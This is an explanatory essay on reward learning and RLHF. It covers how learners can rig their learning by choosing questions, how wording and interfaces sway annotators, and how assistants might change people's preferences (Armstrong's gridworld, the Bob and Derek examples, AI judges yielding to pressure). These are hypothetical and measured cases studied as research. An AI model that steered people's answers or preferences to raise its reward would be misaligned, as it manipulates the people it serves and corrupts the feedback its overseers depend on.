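In the top row, the question is pointless. The ordinary agent knows the mother will say "banker", but its rule switches to R_B only once it hears her say so. It loses an extra 0.4 points by walking to her and back, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent refuses to ask. An answer would commit it to R_D, under which it can score few points, whereas staying officially uncertain lets it count half of the 10 points for the money. It ends up with −0.1 under R_D, the reward function it knows either parent would have given it. A pension assistant might likewise avoid a question whose answer would commit it to a goal that is hard to achieve.

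In the independent case, the agent can go wrong without rigging the expected result. It asks the father because he is closer, but half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then earns nothing and loses 0.3 points for the steps it takes.

The remedy works in this small test, but it depends heavily on the default policy. The mother's answer was correct only because Armstrong and colleagues chose a default of going to her. For Dana, a designer could tell the assistant to act on what she would have said if it had asked about life at 70. The assistant would then have no reason to steer her answer, but the designer, rather than the assistant, would have selected her preference by choosing the question, and the mathematics doesn't determine which question to choose.

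Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance to make it uninfluenceable. They would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent could not satisfy them in an unintended way. Uninfluenceability also does not guarantee that the goal is good. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent whose fixed reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change that function, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

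### Asking for information and asking for reward

A learner can have good reasons to choose one question over another. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, by Cui and Niekum, describes methods that ask the user about situations where the expected information gain is high. Expected information gain is the learner's uncertainty before the answer minus its average uncertainty afterwards. If a child already knows what both parents will say, neither answer provides any information, so a child who asked questions only to gain information would ask neither parent.

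Information helps most useful systems earn reward, so a higher reward from asking a question doesn't show whether a system asked to learn or to steer its result. The two motives are easier to distinguish in the gridworld, where the agent can expect a reward of at most 4.9 if it asks no one. When the parents agree on a career the agent doesn't know, asking raises this to 5.2, because the answer tells the agent which square to visit. When the agent knows that the parents disagree, asking the mother raises it to 9.5, only because asking her lets the agent use a reward function that gives higher rewards. The agent learns nothing from her answer.

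One possible warning sign is that a learner asks a question whose answer it can already predict, then acts as if the answer had settled something. But some predictable answers do settle something. For example, a surgeon has to ask for a patient's consent to an operation even when sure that the patient will agree.

Choosing the most informative question would not fully protect Dana either. Suppose an assistant assumes that she has one fixed ranking, which either opening question would reveal. It would then rate both questions as equally informative, and might choose between them by something as trivial as their order in a list. The assistant has no incentive to get a particular answer, but Dana's contribution still depends on which question it asks.

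### Does a fixed prior prevent rigging?

Shah agrees that the agents in the paper would behave badly, but explains it differently. In the Alignment Newsletter, he describes a robot that has to learn whether Alice likes apples or bananas. The robot assumes she likes whatever she eats. Because apples are easier to grip, it throws away the bananas, leaving Alice only an apple to eat, and concludes that she likes apples. Alice had a real preference all along, so a poor rule for interpreting behaviour is enough to let a learner rig its result, even when the preference isn't constructed.

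According to Shah, the mistake is to train the part of the system that acts but not the rule that interprets what people do, because the acting part then learns to exploit the rule. In an assistance game, by contrast, a single agent maximises the reward it expects under its prior, and the true reward function is fixed from the start, so throwing away the bananas can't change what Alice likes. An agent that reasons correctly within the game would also realise that Alice eating the only fruit left is weak evidence of which fruit she prefers. Commenting on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Shah argued that an optimal agent in such a game must obey conservation of expected evidence, and so cannot rig its learning.

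Armstrong argued in his post that a prior over preferences is of little use without a "bridging law", an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Shah agreed on AXRP (2020), an AI safety podcast, that a learner cannot infer what people want from their behaviour without further assumptions.

Armstrong replied that a system can reason correctly about a fixed reward function and still behave as though it were rigging. Suppose an AI knows that an operation would help a patient, but it may not operate without consent. Its reward function might be

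R = I(consent) × R(operation) + I(no consent) × R(no operation)

where I equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The AI can be completely certain of this reward function from the start. If the operation scores higher than doing nothing, it still gains by persuading the patient to consent. It breaks no rule of probability, and no part of it tricks another.

Armstrong thinks some legitimate human preferences also have this structure, so designers could not simply ban reward functions that have it. People want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. "Avoid hunger" sounds like a single, simple goal, but it can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

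Dana's case fits the formula too. "Give her what she asks for" becomes

R = I(she says 3%) × R₃ + I(she says 10%) × R₁₀

An assistant with this goal has nothing left to learn about its reward function, but it can still raise its score by choosing which question to ask.

Armstrong and Shah agreed on more than their exchange first suggested. Armstrong later added a note saying he had misunderstood Shah, who had claimed only that an optimal agent does not rig its learning relative to the prior of its own assistance game. Shah accepted that a bad prior or update rule could still cause bad behaviour, and said that assistance games don't come close to dealing with people who learn new preferences. Armstrong agreed that there is no rigging if the prior concerns things the AI can't influence, but warned that some priors only seem to be of this kind. For example, an AI that starts at 50–50 between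 cake and death, then updates on what its programmer says, can rig the result by influencing the programmer.

The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call the problem. Shah would describe the consent case as a bad choice of reward function rather than as rigged learning. The label matters to a designer deciding what to fix, but the patient faces the same pressure to consent under either description.

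Preference construction creates a harder problem for Shah's argument, because it removes the fixed reward function that the prior is supposed to describe. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, relax the usual assumption that the human knows their own reward function. They study a robot that helps someone who at first doesn't know it and learns about it from the rewards they receive. But that person is discovering a preference, much as Plott described, rather than constructing one. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, but their human still observes a hidden state of the world that the assistant can't see.

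To use an assistance game for Dana, a designer would have to assume that a single reward function lies behind her two rankings, and so treat at least one of her answers as partly mistaken. An optimal assistant would then have no reason to rig the result. But the assistant would set 10% if the designer assumed that talk of spare money distorts people's judgement, and 3% if the designer assumed the same about talk of old age.

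## How wording and interface shape human feedback data

Designers of RLHF systems already choose the questions people answer and the interface they use to answer them. Several studies have measured how much these choices affect the data. In all of them, researchers, not the learning system, chose the questions.

### Two ways to judge a path

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested ways to make people's choices fit an assumed preference model, using a simple game in which a van crosses a grid. The van typically loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

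Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, and an annotator compares two clips of three moves each. In one clip, the van turns aside for a coin and ends up six moves away, with no more coins on its route. In the other, it drives straight and ends up two moves away.

| | Detour for the coin | Straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned during the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Best final score still possible | 42 | 45 |
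| Points lost compared with the best play | 3 | 0 |

The first row is the partial return, the total reward earned within a clip, and it favours the detour. The last row is the regret, which measures how far the van's moves fell short of the best available ones, and it favours driving straight. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they will pick the detour 73% of the time when they compare clips by partial return, and 5% of the time when they compare them by regret.

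Most RLHF research assumes that annotators judge by partial return. If an annotator who judges by regret picks the straight path, a learner built on that assumption may infer that they dislike coins, because they passed one up. The two measures can differ only in tasks with several steps, so the problem matters less for a chatbot judged on single replies than for an agent that works through a long task.

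### What moved people's choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the two measures and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended measure in a control group and in the intervention group.

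| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then choosing in a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the numbers worked for both measures, but designers can do this only if they already know the reward function. Training also worked for both, although training in regret did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. People in that group found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect they were tired. The new question had a significant effect only for partial return. People already leaned towards regret without any intervention, which left less room to move them further.

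In a follow-up, the van could enter tunnels that took it to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would weigh where the van was likely to end up. The wording had no significant effect on the measure they were targeting, but it moved people's answers significantly towards regret. A designer can therefore change people's answers without being able to predict how.

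The groups that saw different questions were very small. The statistical tests compared more than 430 choices per group, but only nine people made them, and choices made by the same person are not independent. The shift from 55% to 65% is therefore weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.016 suggests.

### Whether the reward function stayed the same

According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, these interventions change how a person turns their reward function into choices, but not the reward function itself. This is plausible in their experiments because the researchers supplied the reward function. They taught participants how many points everything in the game was worth and excluded people who failed a comprehension test.

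The researchers also considered whether the interventions had merely taught people the points more thoroughly. In that case, the best-taught group's choices should have fitted both measures best, but each group's choices generally fitted the measure it had been steered towards.

Outside the game, no table of points fixes people's goals. Someone judging whether a chatbot's reply is supportive may still be working out what they value, and a question about immediate outcomes could change what they value as well as how they answer. Dana's two questions could affect her in the same way, since they bring different reasons to mind. The experiments show that people with the same goal choose differently when the question changes, but they can't rule out that the question also changes goals that are still forming.

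After the training, the researchers stopped asking people which path they preferred. They instead asked the partial-return group which path had "the highest score so far", a question about arithmetic. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), this group gave an average answer of 4.2. The regret group averaged 6.3 on the equivalent question. Some people were therefore recording "preferences" using a rule they only partly agreed with.

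Still, two questions can both be useful if each answer given to the learner is labeled with its question. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, partial return captures that winning is better than losing, while regret captures that buying a ticket was a bad decision.

### Answering as a trainer

People's answers also depend on what they think the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, who found that people often answer differently when they believe they are training a system. Some override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they want it to follow. These people may have stable preferences, but their answers describe how the system should behave, which is not always how they would behave themselves.

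People's feedback also depends on their beliefs about the system's abilities. A mountain road beside a cliff may be the best route for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), using videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

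After excluding inattentive participants and evening out the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third group. The analysis included only answers people were extremely confident in, so it left out the hesitant ones that might have been easiest to influence.

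Annotators can reasonably change their answers after seeing a crash if the crash is typical of the car. In simulations by Dandekar and colleagues, systems generally performed best when the annotator accurately judged how often the system would make mistakes. The researchers recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the system's behaviour, because a designer could also hide its failures to get the answers they want.

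### Four kinds of answer

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four kinds, based on what produced them. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot replies out of 100. In each example, one person rated the same reply more than once.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Ratings |
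|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the task, or a misreading of it | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
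| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 |

The distinction matters because each kind should be handled differently. Ghafouri and colleagues would train on genuine preferences, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and fix the task that produced the artefacts.

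Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave an identical exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts do not show how common each kind is in PRISM, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent answers.

The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement. When someone's rating of a greeting changed, they called it a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain the change. It is therefore unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical to an observer.

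Evidence about wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. It included three pairs of requests that asked for much the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

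Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey on wording, with only 15 participants and two pairs of requests about harm. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, and the difference was significant for one pair. They also report that about 13% of participants (two people) changed a rating by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how so few people could have produced such a large average difference, so the survey adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

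### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent half of annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They split annotators at the median inconsistency score, then repeatedly drew five at a time and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the labels stricter.

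The 18.6% may be an overestimate. In their appendix, the researchers count 17 flipped verdicts among the 150 PluriHarms requests (about 11%) when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 when only the less consistent half does. The 18.6% matches the two counts added together, or 28 of 150.

The inconsistency score is also a doubtful measure of whether someone has a preference. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. But some requests about privacy are much more harmful than others, so an annotator who tells them apart can look less consistent than one who rates them all as dangerous.

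The flipped verdicts show that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the excluded annotators lacked real preferences or that the stricter labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering annotators this way leads to better reward models.

### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if the interface misreported their choice. The experiment adapted the choice-blindness method, which earlier researchers had used with faces and jam. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After half of their choices, they saw a page with a reply presented as their choice and had to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the reply they had rejected.

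Participants failed to point out the swap in 182 of 200 trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. Wu used language models to sort their explanations, then checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation described | Trials |
|---|---|
| The swapped reply, as if they had chosen it | 42 |
| The reply they had really chosen | 69 |
| Neither reply in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |
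| The swap itself | 18 |

The second row complicates the headline figure because in about a third of trials, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice. They seem to have remembered what they liked and overlooked the text in front of them, so they may well have had a real preference. Nine people raised no objection during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have stayed silent out of politeness or haste.

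The 91% also doesn't measure how often real training data are wrong. Annotation platforms don't normally swap people's choices, and in ordinary RLHF the system records the choice before anyone could tamper with an explanation. Standard annotation doesn't require written reasons, and professional platforms often keep both replies on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. The experiment still shows that developers can't rely on annotators to catch an interface that misreports their choices.

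Using AI judges instead of people would not necessarily solve this. Wu told 15 language models, many from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred the reply they had actually rejected. Nine accepted the false report in no more than 1.5% of trials, but some were relying on their own earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models choose without explaining, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 52%. Social pressure was much more effective. When Wu said the other reply was better and asked the models to reconsider, the typical model gave way 91% of the time.

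### Flipped labels

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, using a public dataset from Anthropic with about 161,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. Wu flipped a random share of the labels, so that the rejected reply counted as the preferred one, and trained reward models on the altered data.

For a small model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it took 33%. The small model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice a problem.

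A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking, though. Suppose 95% of people prefer reply A to reply B, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 3. If someone flips a fifth of the labels at random, the share favouring A becomes

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

The gap shrinks to about 1.2, but A still wins. Some of the loss Wu measured reflects the model becoming less confident, as it should when its data are less reliable.

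Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. When half the labels were wrong, this unsurprisingly worked no better than picking at random, because the labels were then random too. But the reward model's scores for the chosen replies still rose as the number of replies increased, so the choices appeared to be improving.

Labeling errors did more damage when they were concentrated in close calls. When Wu flipped 30% of labels at random, the small model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on about 20% of test pairs. When Wu instead flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the two models disagreed on about 40%. Wording probably also has the most influence on close calls, but a new wording is unlikely to reverse all of them, as Wu's experiment did.

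### Does averaging remove the noise?

Defenders of current practice can reply that all this variation is noise, which averages out over enough annotators. The calculation above supports them when errors are random. With enough data, a reward model can still rank replies correctly when a fifth of its labels are wrong, as long as the errors don't favour one kind of reply.

The three pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms show when averaging across annotators cancels out the effects of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points between two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app. The changes went in both directions, and the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. But the averages for the two versions of the reactor request were 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators would have made each average more precise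 without closing the gap between them.

Averaging ratings across people evens out their individual differences, but it can't remove the effect of wording that everyone saw. Using several wordings wouldn't solve this, because the average would depend on which wordings were used and how often. Averaging also does little for a system that serves individuals. If a change in wording raises one person's rating by 30 points and lowers another's by as much, the shifts cancel in the average but remain in each person's rating.

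A more sophisticated reply is that developers could extend the Bradley–Terry model to allow for unreliable annotators and the effects of particular questions. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is possible, but they object that extra noise terms would blur the difference between an answer with no preference behind it and one that holds only under a certain wording, and that the two need different treatment. The objection seems right in principle, but a model that recorded the wording of each question could at least estimate its effect, even if the estimate wouldn't show which wording to act on.

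### From designers to learners

These studies support one part of the argument about steering, the claim that the same people, or similar ones, give different feedback when the question or interface changes. They don't show a learner exploiting this. In ordinary RLHF, the system at most selects which pairs of outputs people compare.

The van experiment suggests how a learner might start to do so. Suppose a system assumes partial return and earns points for predicting annotators' choices. Its assumption fits 55% of their choices when they are asked "Which path do you prefer?" and 65% when they are asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" If the system could choose the wording, it would choose the second question because the answers are easier to predict, and it would then learn what people think about immediate outcomes. It would do this even though its objective doesn't include influencing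 what people end up wanting.

Human designers can have a similar motive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that a designer who had a perfect model of how people form preferences might still want people to follow a different model because it makes the learning algorithm more efficient.

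## When the system changes the person and not only the answer

In the van experiments, the researchers gave people their goals, and the questions changed only how people judged each path. An assistant that talks to someone for months may change the goals too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some. It is hard to say which instruction the assistant should follow, and harder if the assistant helped to change her mind, perhaps because it had learned in training that soothing her health worries satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well.

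### A model in which the person can change

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores every action, a, that the system takes in each state of the world, s. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action can change both the world and the person, with probability

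T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that would happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober person, for example, can have a view about what a bartender should do once that person is drunk. Each step therefore has one score for every state the person could be in, and the model has no rule for choosing among them.

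Carroll and colleagues deliberately define a reward function in practical terms, as whatever the best available learning method would infer about the person at that moment. They doubt that any method will recover one true reward function behind all the changes, or even that one exists. Their model therefore also covers Dana, who has at least two cognitive states, one after each opening question, even if neither lasts.

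A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction baseline, which is how the person's cognitive state would have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than under the baseline. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect and does not itself advance the objective.

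### Converting Bob

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some or do nothing. Showing him some makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his usual self. Bob would score these actions very differently as a conspiracy theorist than as his usual self.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
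| Bob as a sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, and maximises the total. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob is still a sceptic when he sees it. Each later one scores 100. Over H steps, conversion earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps, conversion earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. With any longer horizon, it converts him. Conversion earns 100 against 30 over three steps, and 800 against 100 over ten.

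It is unclear which option is better, because the sceptic and the conspiracy theorist rank them differently. The sceptic gives ten steps of conspiracy theories a total score of −1,000 and ten steps of inaction a total of 100. The conspiracy theorist gives them 1,000 and −1,000, respectively.

The scores alone do not justify siding with the sceptic, as most people would. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and so are the effects of each action. A rule that uses only this information must treat them alike, so if it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana.

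The model leaves out the fact that the conspiracy theories are false, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions. But they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant for a system that has to deal with many different situations.

Someone might also defend the system that converts Bob by saying that the sceptic should have scored the first step far below −100 if he really hated the idea of spending years as a conspiracy theorist. But then he would be setting his score in response to his other self's scores. The conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever. Adding up satisfaction as it occurs also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs.

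Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong with that assumption. In their example, a person in one state rates inaction 5 and influence 0. In a second state, which influence brings about, the person rates inaction 25 and influence 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states, yet a system that maximises total satisfaction, as the person rates it at each step, influences them at every step except the last, because they rate everything higher in the second state. The system acts against the person's wishes in both states, even though moving someone into a more contented state might be kind.

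### Fixing the initial preferences

An obvious remedy is to score everything by the person's initial preferences. The system then gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, and if he starts as a sceptic, it leaves him alone.

If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, though, the system feeds him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he became a sceptic, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on fresh feedback would not necessarily help, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to retraining for a different reason, which is that AI systems can change what words such as "fairness" mean in practice while people keep expressing their preferences in the old vocabulary.

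Carroll and colleagues use the video game *Overcooked* to show how the two objectives can lead a robot to act differently. Players put onions into each soup and then deliver it on a plate. The example imagines a player who at first enjoys only the deliveries but comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A robot partner that maximises enjoyment as it occurs might block the plates until the player learns to like handling onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences might stop them from ever adding an onion, even when this would improve the score, in case they came to like it.

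An assistant that optimises for someone's initial preferences can even cause them to lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and score each step −10. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes, even though its own actions led him to lose the ambition it is satisfying.

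A simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that lock-in could also affect groups. In the simulation, people with personal AI assistants had to adapt their values to gradual changes and sudden shocks. Assistants strongly aligned to fixed values slowed this adaptation and could leave individuals and groups with values that no longer suited their circumstances. Assistants that adapted reduced this risk. The simulation represents values as points in an abstract space, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't measure how strong it would be among real people.

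An assistant can more easily defend adapting to a changed preference when it didn't cause the change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants can keep up with such changes over months of conversation. One of its users likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct frameworks, without telling the assistant so. An assistant that keeps asking Socratic questions has failed to update. If the assistant had spent those months discouraging Socratic discussion, it would be less clear that it should follow the new preference.

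### How far ahead the system plans

Bob was safe from a system that planned two steps ahead but not from one that planned three, which suggests that designers should keep planning horizons short. Others have argued for longer ones. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's mind, a system trained on single conversations cannot learn how to do it. A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, because the system has more time to make up for an initial loss, as it does with Bob. But it can also discourage influence by including losses that come later. Clickbait earns a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that counts only the next click will use clickbait, but it may not if it also counts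 later clicks. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the second effect, for a system that maximises satisfaction as it occurs. It covers simple cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states, the system can move them from the first to the second but not back, and nothing happens by chance. If the person's average long-run score after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, then for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person. This is true however large the initial loss is. If a change lost a million points at first and then gained one extra point a day, it would make up the loss after about a million days.

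The theorem does not cover benefits that fade, and for these the effect of the horizon can reverse. In one of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. From two to five steps it is possible but not worthwhile, from six to 15 it is optimal, and from 16 onwards it is again not worthwhile. Extending the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create an incentive for influence, and extending it further to 20 would remove it. A real system has many ways to influence people, each with its own thresholds, so changing the horizon to remove one incentive may create another.

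It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might choose only the next video, but base that choice on a prediction of how long the user will keep watching altogether. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that planned the whole session.

### Eight objectives compared

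Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts. In the table, Bob starts as a sceptic, Derek starts as an ambitious non-poet, and the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | What it rewards | Converts Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step, as scored by the person at that step | Yes | No | Pays for changing people into higher scorers |
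| Final | Every step, as scored by the person at the end | Yes | Yes | Ignores everyone the person was before |
| Initial | Every step, as scored by the person at the start | No | Yes | Locks preferences in, or pushes people away from them |
| Natural shifts | Each step, as scored by the person they would have been under inaction | No | Yes | Cannot reward improvement beyond the baseline, and can still cause influence |
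| Constrained real-time | Real-time scores, but only for policies that leave the baseline development unchanged | No | No | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | The next step only, as scored by the person now | No | Yes | Misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Every step, as scored by one chosen cognitive state | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone must choose the state, and the system may push the person away from it |
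| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible self accepts over inaction | No | No | Often allows only inaction |

Some objectives that leave Bob alone make Derek a poet, while the real-time objective leaves Derek alone but not Bob. The constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD get both cases right, but by having the system do nothing. Diana's case has the same structure as Bob's, so they also leave her on the couch.

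Existing methods resemble several of these objectives, though their designers didn't deliberately choose one. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the real-time objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Inverse reinforcement learning is closest to the initial objective. The comparison for RLHF depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, RLHF resembles the final objective, because annotators judge a reply only after reading it all, and the system can gain by flattering them or sounding authoritative along the way. If each whole reply is a step, RLHF looks myopic. Carroll and colleagues stress that these comparisons need idealised assumptions, such as that everyone's cognitive state changes according to the same rules. Without them, a reward model blends the views of many people in many states, and we have little reason to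 expect it to balance those views correctly.

### Ignoring the route through the person

The natural-shifts objective resembles an earlier proposal in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The paper describes some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and easy for a motivated system to do harm by changing them. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. Designers can train a system so that it has nothing to gain from changing people's preferences, without having to work out which preferences it should encourage.

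An action can raise the system's reward directly, as when a good recommendation pleases the user, or by changing the user's preferences, as when a recommendation makes the user easier to please. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effect. In training, the system receives the reward its action would have earned if the user's preferences had developed as they would have after some default action.

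Designers can estimate that development by simulating what would have happened under a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how preferences normally change, or holding preferences fixed at their current value. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy in which an agent obeys the message an envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. Farquhar and colleagues show that this remedy is a version of the same idea.

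They illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained to treat the person's position as fixed gains nothing from pushing, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one.

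Designers usually want this flexibility, but it lets a system act on changes it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also consider an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, and that sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then uses the clear path. Likewise, a system that converted Bob by accident, and took his current preferences as fixed at each new step, would go on to serve his preferences as a conspiracy theorist.

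The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but the system can still change them as a side effect. It is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, which means that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people can think critically and hear from many sides. But they cannot prove stability, and in a recommender simulation their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without stopping it.

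Derek's case shows why Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of influence. Derek would stay ambitious if his assistant did nothing, so the natural-shifts objective scores everything by the preferences he has while ambitious. The assistant makes him a poet because the ambitious Derek values poetry, and the change in his preferences is a side effect. The assistant has no incentive to control his preferences under the definition Farquhar and colleagues use, but it has an incentive for influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition because every optimal policy changes him. The narrower definition is better for explaining why a system behaves as it does, but the broader one is better for predicting what will happen to Derek.

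Experiments cannot in general measure a path-specific effect that plays out over more than one step, because nobody can observe how a person would have responded to an action if it had not changed their preferences. Designers therefore have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about how people change.

### Influence that every self would accept

Removing all influence would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose an objective that permits influence as long as every version of the person would accept it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

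EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

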